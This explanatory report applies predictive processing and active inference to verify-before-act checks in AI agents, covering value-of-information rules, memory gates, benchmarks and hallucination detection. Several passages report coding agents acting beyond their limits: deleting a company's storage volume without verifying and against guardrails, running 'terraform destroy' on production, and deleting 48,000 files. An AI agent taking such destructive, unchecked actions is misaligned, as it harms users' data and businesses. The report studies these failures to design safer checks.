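# Predictive processing and verify-before-act loops in AI agents: what checking facts before acting does and does not guarantee

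## What predictive processing says and what an agent loop does

Predictive processing is a theory from neuroscience and philosophy that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the difference to correct its picture of the world. In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It runs a search or edits a file, reads the result, and picks its next step. Engineers now give such agents access to live systems, where an agent that acts on false information can do a lot of damage quickly.

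Many designers have responded with a verify-before-act loop, in which the agent proposes an action, something checks the facts the action rests on, and the action goes ahead only after that check. The loop clearly resembles predictive processing, and some designers took the idea from there, while others arrived at it in other ways. How much protection the loop gives depends on how a prediction gets corrected and on what the agent does between reading a fact and acting on it.

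### Prediction, error and precision

In the 1860s the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that seeing involves inferences we do not notice making. Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the eye, and past experience determines which one we see. For example, a person who takes up very little of the view looks far away, not tiny. The neuroscientist Karl Friston restated this idea in terms of modern statistics. His 2005 paper, *A theory of cortical responses*, starts from the problem that we cannot in general work backwards from sensations to their causes. When one object stands in front of another, the light alone does not show what is behind.

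Friston proposes that the brain has a generative model, an internal model of what one would observe if the world were in a given state. The brain guesses a state, generates the input that guess implies, and compares it with the actual input. It then adjusts the guess until the mismatch, called the prediction error, is as small as possible.

In *Embodied Prediction* (2015), the philosopher Andy Clark explains the theory using a small artificial neural network that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex. As Clark describes it, each layer of the network predicts the activity of the layer below. Predictions travel down, and only the errors travel up. Rao and Ballard trained the network on patches of natural images and gave it no task except to predict them. Some of its units then behaved like certain cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, which fire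 strongly at a short line and less as the line gets longer. That is puzzling if the cells are line detectors. In the network, it happens because short edges in natural scenes are usually pieces of longer ones, so the higher layer predicts a long line. The units signal errors in that prediction, so they fire more at a short line than at a long one. When Rao and Ballard cut the downward connections, the effect disappeared in 23 of the 28 units that had shown it.

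The result shows that prediction can produce such responses, but not that the cortex produces them this way. Clark points out that a rival model by Spratling implements the same principles with a different flow of prediction and error.

A prediction error holds more information than an alarm bell because it specifies what is wrong. Clark illustrates this with a parlour game in which one player describes from memory a room that only the other can see, and the second player speaks only to correct mistakes. The first player says there is a vase of yellow flowers on the table, and the second says the colour is wrong. The first tries red, hears nothing, and the two have agreed on a description. One more guess was enough because the correction showed that only the colour was wrong. The game also treats silence as agreement, a convention that causes trouble in machines because it is safe only if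 the second player is really looking.

How far should an error move a belief? Senses are noisy, and some surprises mean nothing. A brain that revised its model after every one of them would end up fitting the noise, as *Can Bayesian Theories of Autism Spectrum Disorder Help Improve Clinical Practice?* explains. So the theory gives each signal a precision, which is how reliable the brain takes it to be. Mathematically, precision is the inverse of variance. For a single quantity with bell-shaped uncertainty, the rule is:

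new belief = old belief + [sensory precision / (sensory precision + prior precision)] × prediction error

Suppose someone believes a room is at 20 degrees, with precision 4, and a thermometer reads 26. The prediction error is 6. If the thermometer is poor, with precision 1, the fraction in brackets is 1/5 and the belief moves by 1.2, to 21.2. If the thermometer's precision is 4, the same as the belief's, the fraction is 1/2 and the belief moves by 3, to 23.

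Several readings from an unreliable source can count as much as one from a reliable source. Precisions add, so after the first reading from the poor thermometer, the belief of 21.2 has precision 5. A second reading of 26 moves the belief to 22, and after four such readings it reaches 23, the same as after one reading from the better thermometer. Treating the two as equivalent is justified only if the errors in the repeated readings are independent. If the room is at 20 and the poor thermometer always reads six degrees high, four readings still move the belief to 23, with the same confidence.

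The rule also assumes that the room's temperature doesn't change. If the room may have warmed up since it was last checked, the old belief should be given less precision. If the possible drift adds 0.75 to the belief's variance of 0.25, the variance becomes 1 and the precision drops from 4 to 1. The same poor thermometer then moves the belief to 23 instead of 21.2.

People apply something like this rule to their own actions, and can get it wrong. *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes* uses the same formula, written with variances, to model how participants in a target task judged where a ball had ended up. In the model, the target is the prior belief and the ball's true final position is the evidence. The more precise the prior, the closer the estimate is to the target, so a very confident player hardly notices a miss. An agent that issues a command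 and assumes it succeeded is the limiting case.

*Action Prevents Error* (Vance, 2017) describes two ways to remove a prediction error. One is to revise the model to fit the input, and the other is to act on the world so that the input fits the model. Someone who expects a room to be 20 degrees and reads 26 on the thermometer can accept that the room is warm or open a window. Active inference extends the theory to action, including bodily movement. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of a moving hand. Because the hand is not yet moving, the prediction produces an error, which reflexes remove by moving the hand.

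The prediction that starts a movement is therefore false when the brain makes it. In a 2013 book that Vance quotes, Jakob Hohwy, another philosopher who helped to develop the theory, pointed out that the brain could just as well correct the prediction to match the still hand, and then nobody would ever move. The most prominent answer to this puzzle again appeals to precision. The brain shifts the weight it gives to the competing signals, so that the prediction can override the evidence that the hand is still.

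Actions can also gather information. Vance cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that active inference should include actions that might disconfirm a prediction or distinguish between rival hypotheses. *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* (2026) gives everyday examples, such as people turning their heads, shifting their attention or exploring when a discrepancy persists. The formal theory ranks possible actions by expected free energy, a score that is lower for actions expected to bring preferred outcomes or useful information.

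### The loop inside an agent

The agent loop is much simpler. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave it an early and influential form. The model receives a context, which is the record of everything that has happened in the task. It may write a thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, and then it proposes an action. A program carries out the action, and the result goes into the context as an observation. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The context at step t is c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a is an action, and the model picks the next action from a distribution π(a_t | c_t).

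A thought adds text to the agent's context but doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. If a thought contains an invented fact, that fact stays in the context alongside things the agent did observe, and later steps can build on it. An agent's "beliefs" can simply mean whatever it treats as fact when it picks an action, regardless of the source.

Yao and colleagues tested the loop with PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and on claims to confirm or refute. The model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. With these tools, it scored higher on the claims than it did when reasoning without them (60.9% against 56.3%), but slightly lower on the questions (27.4% against 29.4%). They also read 200 transcripts by hand, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Invented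 facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the sampled failures with them. But faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of the failures with tools against 16% without, and another 23% of the failures with tools came from searches that found nothing useful.

Later work questioned how much the written reasoning contributes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the method's success in a text-based household game to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to mixing reasoning with action. That is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of planning, but a sentence fetched from Wikipedia is still evidence that the model did not make up. The same cycle of thought, action and observation still appears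 in the methods of *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper about industrial 3D printing.

### Probes, writes and two kinds of wrong belief

The ReAct agent's commands on Wikipedia could not hurt anyone because they only read information. A probe is a read-only action that an agent takes to learn the current state of something. A write is an action that changes the outside world, such as sending a message, deleting a file, buying a ticket, or editing a record. A probe takes some time and money but leaves things as they were, so an agent can correct a careless probe with another one, whereas some writes cannot be undone.

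A write goes wrong when it rests on a false belief, and agents form false beliefs in two ways. One is hallucination, where no observation ever supported the belief. In late April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent ran into an obstacle and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. When the head of PocketOS asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, adding "I didn't verify." TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent also admitted it had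 not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. A model's later account of its own motives is weak evidence of what happened inside it, but a belief about what the command would affect, formed without checking the documentation, fits the definition of hallucination well.

A stale belief is one that was true when the agent learned it but no longer is. For example, an agent lists the files in a folder, a colleague renames one, and ten minutes later the agent sends a client a link to the old name. Benchmark answers can also go stale. Yao and colleagues found that some official answers to their Wikipedia questions seemed out of date, so an agent with current information could lose marks for it.

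Hallucinated and stale beliefs need different remedies. Searching the context for the observation behind a belief may reveal that a hallucinated belief has none. The same search won't expose a stale belief, because its observation is there and was correct when made. Detecting a stale belief requires a new observation or knowledge of what has happened since the last one. In terms of the update rule, both beliefs have too much precision, the hallucinated one because no observation supported it and the stale one because its precision wasn't reduced as its observation aged.

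### Before the write and after it

A designer can put a check before or after the write. In the earlier check, the agent probes the facts the action depends on and proceeds only if they hold. In the later one, it compares the result with what it expected. The later check is closer to prediction error and can catch effects that nobody thought to ask about beforehand, but by then the change has already happened. It also needs an expectation fixed in advance and a real observation to compare with it, both of which are easy to leave out. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, but an agent shouldn't treat that silence as proof, because the command, unlike the partner in Clark's game, may not have checked the outcome.

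An accident that the engineer Alexey Grigorev had on 26 February 2026 involved both places for a check. Grigorev (2026) describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and Nolan (2026) reported it for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Terraform's "plan" command is a probe because it lists the changes Terraform would make. Its "apply" and "destroy" commands are writes.

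Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure. The agent ran "plan" and then "apply", and Terraform began to build everything from scratch. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, knew that the infrastructure already existed, and stopped the run after only some duplicates had been created. He caught the error partway through the write because he could compare the list with what he expected. The agent had run "plan" as a probe, but nobody compared its result with anything before the write began.

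The second error was worse. Grigorev told the agent to use Amazon's command-line tool to work out which resources were duplicates, and to delete only those. Meanwhile he copied over the Terraform archive from his old computer. He did not notice the agent unpack it, which replaced the new state file with an old one that listed the production systems of an online course platform. At some point the agent stopped deleting items one at a time and proposed "terraform destroy", saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev writes that this "looked logical", and he let it run.

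Running "destroy" would have been logical before the archive arrived, because the state file then covered only the resources from the interrupted run. Afterwards, the same command removed the platform's database, network, servers and automatic backups, along with two and a half years of students' work. The belief that "destroy" would remove only the duplicates was no longer true, because the agent itself had unpacked the archive.

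A probe would have caught this, because Terraform can list everything a "destroy" would remove without removing it, and the production database would have been on the list. The agent had looked at the resources earlier, but to prepare for a different write, deleting individual items it had picked out. The check after the write came when Grigorev opened the course platform and found it down. Amazon's support staff then found a backup that he could not see in his own account and restored it a day later.

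Grigorev no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands; he reads each plan and runs the commands himself. Nolan points out that Claude Code could already be set to ask permission before certain actions, and that some programmers prefer to let it decide more on its own, partly to save time. A permission request probably would not have saved this database. Grigorev was watching when the agent proposed "destroy", and he let it pass because the reasoning sounded right, when he needed to see the list of what the command would destroy.

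Such accidents still happen. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person who checks afterwards is too late, and a comparison after the write can limit the damage only if it runs automatically between small steps.

Designers disagree about how an agent should check its actions. Those who work from active inference would have the agent use expected uncertainty to decide when to probe, so that it probes when what it may learn justifies the effort. Others want the agent to test every proposed action against fresh evidence before running it. Still others would have the agent predict the outcome of each step and compare the prediction with what happens as the work proceeds. Some engineers would enforce the checks in outside code that the agent cannot override, instead of leaving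 the decision to the model.

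## The case for letting expected uncertainty decide when to check

Checks take time and money, and many only confirm what the agent already believed. An agent that checked every fact before every step would be slow and would ask its user too many questions. Designers who use active inference therefore treat a check as one more action for the agent to weigh. The agent assigns a probability to each of its beliefs, predicts what a check could reveal, and checks when the expected gain outweighs the time and money required.

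In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) apply this idea to agents built on language models. They separate context actions, which mainly bring in information, from task actions, which commit the agent to a result. Context actions include asking a user which client they meant, and reading a file or calling a tool to fill in a missing detail, while sending the invoice is a task action. This distinction is close to the one between probes and writes, except that a task action can also be an answer that changes nothing outside the conversation.

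### How expected free energy scores an action

Suppose the task depends on some fact x that the agent doesn't know for certain. Its belief, q(x), gives a probability to each possible value of x. The agent also needs p(o | x, a), the probability that action a will produce observation o if x is the truth. From these it can work out, before doing anything, how likely each observation is:

q(o | a) = Σ_x p(o | x, a) q(x)

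Bayes' rule then gives the belief it would hold after seeing that observation:

q(x | o, a) = p(o | x, a) q(x) / q(o | a)

In active inference, perception means choosing the belief that minimizes variational free energy, the average of log q(x) − log p(x, o) under that belief. Planning needs a different score because the observation hasn't arrived yet. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which describes a conversational agent that chooses its next move by expected free energy, sets out the conversion. The agent averages over the observations it predicts. It splits p(x, o) into its later belief about x and the probability of the observation, and then replaces that probability with p*(o), a distribution that favours the observations it wants. The result is expected free energy:

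G(a) = E[log q(x) − log q(x | o, a) − log p*(o)]

= E[−log p*(o)] − E[KL(q(x | o, a) ‖ q(x))]

E stands for the average over what the agent predicts. The term with p*(o) is the expected risk, which is large when the action will probably lead to unwanted observations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one, and it is zero when an observation changes nothing. Its average is the expected information gain. The agent picks the action with the lowest G, so it can choose an informative action that does nothing for the task directly. The formula puts preferences where a forecast would normally go, just as a brain can start reaching for a cup by predicting a hand that is already moving. Other versions of the formula include a separate penalty for ambiguous observations, which Dutta and colleagues leave out because the answers in their main tests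 contain no noise.

Expected information gain is also called mutual information, written I(x; o | a). A sample game from Dutta and colleagues shows how to calculate it. A model must identify one of 25 equally likely places, so its uncertainty is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. It asks whether the place is coastal. The answer is no, which leaves nine places and 3.17 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 1.47 bits. A yes would have left 16 places, a gain of 0.64 bits. Weighting the two gains by their probabilities, 9/25 and 16/25, gives an expected gain of 0.94 bits. An even split would have given 1 bit.

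### Two rules for when to check

If the agent has no preference among the possible answers, the risk term is the same for every probe and only information matters. Dutta and colleagues show that the agent should then gather information exactly when

I(x; o | a) > λ c(a)

Here c(a) is the amount of tokens, time or effort the probe uses, and λ converts that amount into units of information. If several probes pass, the agent chooses the one with the largest difference between the two sides.

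This information rule has an obvious limitation, which is that bits don't measure harm. An agent can be very unsure about something that makes no difference to the task. When a designer can put a number on the damage from a wrong action, Dutta and colleagues use a loss rule instead. Write ℓ(d, x) for the loss from decision d when the truth is x, and R(q) for the expected loss of the best decision available under belief q. The agent should probe when

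R(q) − E[R(q(x | o, a))] > λ c(a)

The left side is how much the agent expects its loss to fall if it looks before deciding. Decision theorists have called this the value of information since the 1960s. The information rule is the special case in which the agent's decision is to state a probability for each possibility, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one.

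Dutta and colleagues turn the rules into a procedure that the agent repeats at every turn:

1. It proposes a few context actions and a set of task actions.
2. For each context action, it predicts the possible observations and the belief that would follow from each.
3. It scores each context action by expected free energy or, if it knows the losses, by the loss rule.
4. If no context action beats acting now once its price is included, it takes the best task action. Otherwise it carries out the best context action, updates its belief with the result, and starts again.

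Suppose an agent has to book one of two meeting rooms and is 90% sure which one its user wants. A wrong booking is a loss of 100, a perfect check is a loss of 2, and λ is 1. Booking without checking has an expected loss of 10% of 100, or 10. A perfect check would remove that loss and add only 2, so the agent checks. If the agent is 99% sure, booking without checking has an expected loss of 1. A check could save at most 1, which is less than the 2 it adds, so the agent books without checking.

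With a perfect check, the break-even chance of being wrong is the loss from checking divided by the loss from a mistake. Here that is 2%, so the agent should check whenever it is less than 98% sure. If deleting the wrong volume would be 100,000 times as bad as checking, the agent should check unless it is more than 99.999% sure. An agent following this rule therefore checks far more before a dangerous write than before a trivial one, without anyone having to list the dangerous ones.

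Both rules depend on the agent's probabilities being right. Suppose that when the agent is 99% sure of a room, it is right only 60% of the time. Skipping the check then has an expected loss of 40, while checking has a loss of only 2. But the agent puts 99% into the formula, gets an expected loss of 1, and skips the check. If the agent is completely certain of something false, it will never check under either rule, because its belief has no uncertainty left to remove and every probe has an expected information gain of zero. This can easily happen with a stale belief.

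*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which derives the information rule as a limiting case of expected free energy, identifies the estimate of an interaction's value as the bottleneck for its own design's gains. Agents could in principle learn better estimates from experience, but a single run shows what happened with a tool call or without it, never both, as *ToolGate* (2026) points out for agents that work with images. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) starts from the premise that models often make poor choices about when to use a tool. It compares the alternatives by testing models with no tool, with a tool on every task, and with the choice left to the model.

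### What an unreliable check is worth

Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose the room check is right only 80% of the time, and the agent is again 90% sure of one room. If the check agrees, the chance that the agent is wrong falls from 10% to 2.7%. If the check disagrees, it rises to 31%, but the agent's original choice is still more likely to be right. The agent books the same room either way, so this check on its own has no value for the decision. Yet it supplies about 0.1 bits of information on average, so under the information rule the agent would still run it if it used few enough resources.

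Checking can become worthwhile if the agent can make a second check whose errors are independent of the first's. If both checks disagree with the agent, its original room has only a 36% chance of being right, and it should switch. Suppose the agent checks once and repeats the check only after a disagreement. It spends 2.52 on checking on average, and its expected loss falls from 10 to 7.2. The saving of 2.8 is slightly more than it spends, so the plan is worthwhile. But an agent that looks only one step ahead values the first check at zero, so it makes neither check.

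Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*) ran into both effects when they built AMV-Guard, a gate for agents that act on stored memories. Before each write, the gate works out which remembered facts the write depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and decides whether to proceed, check, or decline. They prove that one natural way to score a check, by how much it is expected to lower the loss of the proposed action, always fails because the expected reduction is zero. In the room example, a 74% chance of a 2.7% risk and a 26% chance of a 31% risk average out to the original 10%. A check is useful only if some result would make the agent do something else.

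Looking two steps ahead also mattered in practice. With Wang and colleagues' settings, a gate that evaluated one check at a time let through only 17% of the safe actions. It blocked the rest because no single check seemed worth making. When the gate could plan two checks together, it let through 100%.

The option to decline also changes how useful a check is. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. Before posting some printed documents, the agent should use the address without checking, because a mistake would matter less than the effort of checking. Before shipping something valuable, it should confirm the address, and decline if it can't. At still higher stakes, an unreliable check can become pointless again. Suppose a wrong booking means a loss of 1,000, declining means a loss of 20, and the agent can make only one check, which is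 right 80% of the time. Even if the check agrees with the agent, booking has an expected loss of 27, which is more than the loss from declining, so the agent should decline without checking.

### Tests of the loss rule

Wang and colleagues tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents, for example, send messages and change phone settings. The agent's memories came from an earlier session, and in many cases the researchers had changed the environment since. Some facts could not be checked, and some checks gave wrong results. The table shows the main results on 640 test cases, each run three times. "Harmful" is the share of cases in which the gate let a harmful action through, and "proceeded" is the share in which it let any action through.

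| Policy | Harmful | Average checking cost | Proceeded | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Make every check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| AMV without adapting to results | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

Running every check used the most resources and still allowed harmful actions in almost a quarter of cases, so more checking isn't automatically safer. A gate also has to detect when the evidence it can get isn't good enough. AMV-Guard used a third fewer resources than the version that did not adapt, and neither let a harmful action through. That result covers only errors in the remembered facts. It excludes 40 of the 640 cases, in which the agent had misunderstood the request or picked the wrong action to begin with. When Wang and colleagues counted harm from every source, the rate was 7%.

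They also tested whether the gate responded to the stakes by changing only the size of the loss while keeping the action and the memories the same. The gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. In the high-loss cases it never went ahead with a harmful action, while a version that ignored the size of the loss did so 64% of the time.

Much of this success depends on correcting the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues combined the model's stated confidence with other clues, such as the age and source of the memory, and fitted the combination to past cases where they knew the answer. The average gap between stated and actual accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.08. So the room-booking agent's overconfidence can be corrected when there is a record of similar cases to learn from.

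Recalibrating the gate worked less well in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where Wang and colleagues tested the gate's decision rule without the full system for finding the relevant facts. Harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19% with no checks. But the agent finished 28% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% with no checks and 11% when it made every check.

The same problem arises when an agent is unsure what its user wants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the loss rule to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. A language model estimated the probability of each thing the user might want, simulated the possible answers to each question, and calculated how much asking would improve its final choice. The tasks included guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. Without any tuning,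 the method matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the competitors for each task and penalty for asking.

The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a game that mixed animals with diagnoses, it led its best competitor by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05 per question but trailed by 0.90 when it was 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not, on average, lose more points by asking questions than it gained from the answers, so the model was probably overvaluing its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonable for animals but less so for illnesses, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

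### How well models choose their questions

An agent that decides to check must also find a good check. Dutta and colleagues built a benchmark for this skill, Optimal Question Asking, which is a form of Twenty Questions played on a fixed table. The model tries to identify a hidden item by asking about one listed attribute at a time, and the answers are always true. One version uses 25 or 100 real places, cars or animals, with yes-or-no answers. The other uses 100, 200 or 300 abstract objects with eight attributes, such as colour and material, each with up to five values.

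Because every answer simply removes the candidates that don't fit, the remaining uncertainty is known exactly after each turn. Dutta and colleagues could also compute the best possible strategy. If C is the set of candidates left and C_v is the part that would remain after answer v, the lowest expected number of further questions is

Cost(C) = min over attributes of [1 + Σ_v (|C_v| / |C|) Cost(C_v)]

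with a cost of zero when no question can narrow the set further. This optimal solver can beat a player that always asks the question with the highest immediate information gain. A question that splits the candidates evenly may leave groups that the remaining attributes separate badly.

Dutta and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. All made steady progress but still asked avoidable questions compared with the solver. The researchers plot the gaps as curves of remaining uncertainty and don't give an average number of extra questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier and played without tools, so they had to keep track of up to 300 candidates without a program to filter the table. The benchmark also doesn't test the decision to stop, because the game continues until no useful question is left.

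*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) suggests that much of this weakness goes away when a program does the calculation. It tested language models on a version of Battleship in which players can ask questions in ordinary language about where the ships are. Many of the models asked uninformative questions and chose poor shots. The researchers then added a procedure that sampled possible boards and used them to estimate what each question would reveal. With it, the small model Llama-4-Scout went from winning 8% of its games against humans to winning 82%, and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about a hundredth of GPT-5's cost. The program could generate realistic boards because Battleship has known rules, but an agent in a company's live systems has no such set of possible states to sample from.

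Dutta and colleagues also ran a small test closer to ordinary work. A model had to write product descriptions without knowing whether the user wanted a formal or friendly tone, a short or medium length, and bullet points or a paragraph. It could ask up to three questions, each with a higher penalty than the one before. An automatic checker tested length and format but not tone. The best policy gave format the most weight and tone the least, and asked at most two questions. It passed 9 of 24 new tasks using about 219 tokens each, while a model that asked nothing passed 1 using about 112. A question about tone would have removed as much uncertainty as one about format, but would not have helped the model pass. The hand-set weights account for this, as a rough substitute for the loss rule.

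These rules are compatible with reinforcement learning (RL), the method of training agents by reward. Dutta and colleagues write that they "do not treat active inference as a rival to RL". If a designer sets the reward for an observation to log p*(o) and adds a bonus for information gained, the two approaches have the same objective. In their view, the advantage of expected free energy is that it makes gathering evidence an explicit part of the choice. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) notes that information gain depends on what the agent already believes, so the score isn't an ordinary sum of rewards attached to states of the world. For example, an agent that asks the same question twice learns nothing the second time, even though the world hasn't changed. Whether anyone needs the theory to arrive at the rules is a separate question. Kenny (2026), in *Active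 Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives active inference without expected free energy.

### Probes that change things, and probes nobody thought of

The loss rule assumes that looking does no harm beyond using resources. Under that assumption, information that takes no resources to get can never hurt an agent acting alone, because the agent can ignore it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes a world where the assumption fails. The agent can travel back in time and change anything except what it has already read in a record. It needs to get a golden dragon head onto a van. A photo has a 70% chance of showing the head still on its stand, and once the agent has seen that, it can no longer go back and move the head. Looking at the photo therefore cuts its chance of success from 100% to 30%.

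Many ordinary tests change what they measure. *BRAIN* (2026) describes an active-inference agent that manages a mobile network. To find out how one part of the network is doing, the agent can give it more capacity and see whether its data rate improves. This test is a write, and an agent that minimises expected free energy favours it partly because it is informative. A designer who wants such an agent to be careful has to add a penalty for possible damage, since the information term only rewards what the agent learns.

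The formula also leaves out the harm that gathering some information can do. Dutta and colleagues warn that someone could use an agent skilled at asking revealing questions to profile people or extract sensitive details. They suggest adding a penalty for information about sensitive matters and asking for consent before collecting personal data.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a limit that applies even with perfect estimates. It starts from a 1994 distinction in cognitive science by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio between pragmatic actions, which move a task forward, and epistemic actions, which make the next choice easier to get right. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic, while turning the whole cube to see the back is epistemic because it shows more of the puzzle without changing it.

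Liu and colleagues argue that agents need three kinds of epistemic action. They can acquire evidence they don't have, for instance by searching or asking. They can transform evidence that is hard to use, such as by breaking a total into its parts. Or they can intervene to create evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as by building a circuit to find out whether a material conducts electricity. A value-of-information rule can only rank actions the agent has proposed. In Grigorev's accident, the rule could have picked a preview of the "destroy" command only if the agent had proposed one.

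That makes the opening step of Dutta and colleagues' procedure, where the agent proposes its context actions, very important. Liu and colleagues make an argument and report no experiment, but they propose a benchmark that would keep the task and the model fixed and vary which kinds of epistemic action are available. One comparison would give the agent the action it needs, and another would leave the agent to work out that it needs that action.

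### Other designs that draw on the theory

Several researchers have applied more of predictive processing to AI than a rule for checking, but most of this work is still untested. One is Rajesh Rao, who built the 1999 network of the visual cortex with Dana Ballard. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model can write that an avocado is soft without knowing what softness is, because it has never pressed one. They would add separate networks that choose actions and a world model that predicts the results. The world model would receive a copy of each chosen action, as the brain's sensory areas receive copies of its motor commands. The system could then compare the predicted result with the actual one and reject implausible conclusions. They propose this in a perspective article and haven't built the full system. Its main check comes after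 an action, so it doesn't by itself determine when an agent should check before acting.

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, keeps expected free energy but changes how the agent represents its beliefs. Active-inference programs usually store beliefs and preferences as tables of numbers, which are hard to read and scale up. Wen would have a language model write them as sentences, so that a person could inspect the agent's beliefs and preferences separately. The model would also assess free energy in words, working from two equivalent formulas until its conclusions agreed. This could catch a reasoning error but not a false belief, since both formulas start from the same sentences. Wen says the work "remains conceptual" and suggests testing it on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles.

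Robots may suit the theory better, because they have to act on noisy sensor data with limited time and power. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) argues on engineering grounds for using one process for perception, learning and control, with a robot football team as the example. The paper explicitly offers no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested a tool that scores how likely each answer is to be hallucinated. One of its signals, uptake, measures how much the answer depends on the document the model was given. The tool compares the probability of the answer with and without the document, and a small difference suggests that the model is relying on what it learned in training. Other signals measure whether rewording a claim changes the verdict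 on it, and whether the reworded versions contradict the answer.

Bhatt used 200 examples from HaluBench, a collection of questions, documents and answers, half of them hallucinated. The version without training scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true and false answers. At its best cut-off, it caught 75% of the hallucinations and cleared 82% of the correct answers. Adding more signals and training a classifier raised the score to 0.87.

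One signal Bhatt tested was agreement between explanations. The model explained several times why a claim was true, and Bhatt expected the explanations to agree more often for true claims. This signal didn't help at all, apparently because the model could explain false claims just as coherently. Approving an agent's action because the reasoning sounds right, as Grigorev does, is therefore risky.

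The detector evaluates answers and doesn't block actions. A designer who used it as a gate would have to accept that it misses a quarter of the hallucinations at that cut-off. It would also be poor at detecting stale beliefs. An answer that repeats an out-of-date document still shows high uptake, because the document shaped the answer.

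## The case for testing each action against fresh evidence

An agent that follows the loss rule never checks a belief it is certain of, even when the belief is false. Some designers avoid this by having a verifier check the facts behind every proposed write, however confident the agent is. This approach needs no theory of how brains work. Its premise is that a check helps when it brings in evidence about that write that the agent lacked or wasn't using.

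More thinking can't replace fresh evidence. Song and Cai (2026) point out in *Ask the World Before Acting* that an agent can reason soundly from an outdated belief and still go wrong, because the information it needs is outside the model.

### Facts an action needs in order to run

The facts an action depends on to run at all are the easiest to check. A coding agent may try to open a file that doesn't exist, or import code under the wrong name. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 records of a coding agent at work and found at least one such mistake in 44% of them. When the agent recovered, it typically needed three extra steps.

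Their tool, StateMirror, is ordinary code with no language model in it. It reads a proposed action a and works out φ(a), the set of conditions the action takes for granted, such as that a certain folder exists. It then looks up each condition p in the current state s of the files and reports the ones that are false:

H(a, s) = {p in φ(a) : p is false in s}

If this set is empty, the action goes ahead. When the tool can't settle a condition, it lets the condition pass.

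Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions that experts had labelled. Its warnings were correct 94% of the time, and its F1 score implies that it caught about 72% of the bad actions. F1 combines these two figures into a score from 0 to 1. StateMirror scored 0.817, while the best language model acting as a judge scored 0.604. The language model typically took almost 18 seconds per action, and StateMirror took 1.5 milliseconds.

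In a live trial on 79 tasks, agents that received these warnings used 16% less time and 12% fewer tokens, but their success rate stayed about the same. This makes sense because a call to a missing file fails with an error message anyway, so the agent learns of its mistake one step later. A write that runs without error but does the wrong thing is more dangerous.

### What agents fail to look at

AppWorld, a benchmark that Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, is a good test for writes of that kind. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. The agent operates them by writing code that can call 457 APIs, which are commands a program offers to other programs. According to *ProST* (2025), the apps contain records for about 100 simulated users, and the benchmark has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios.

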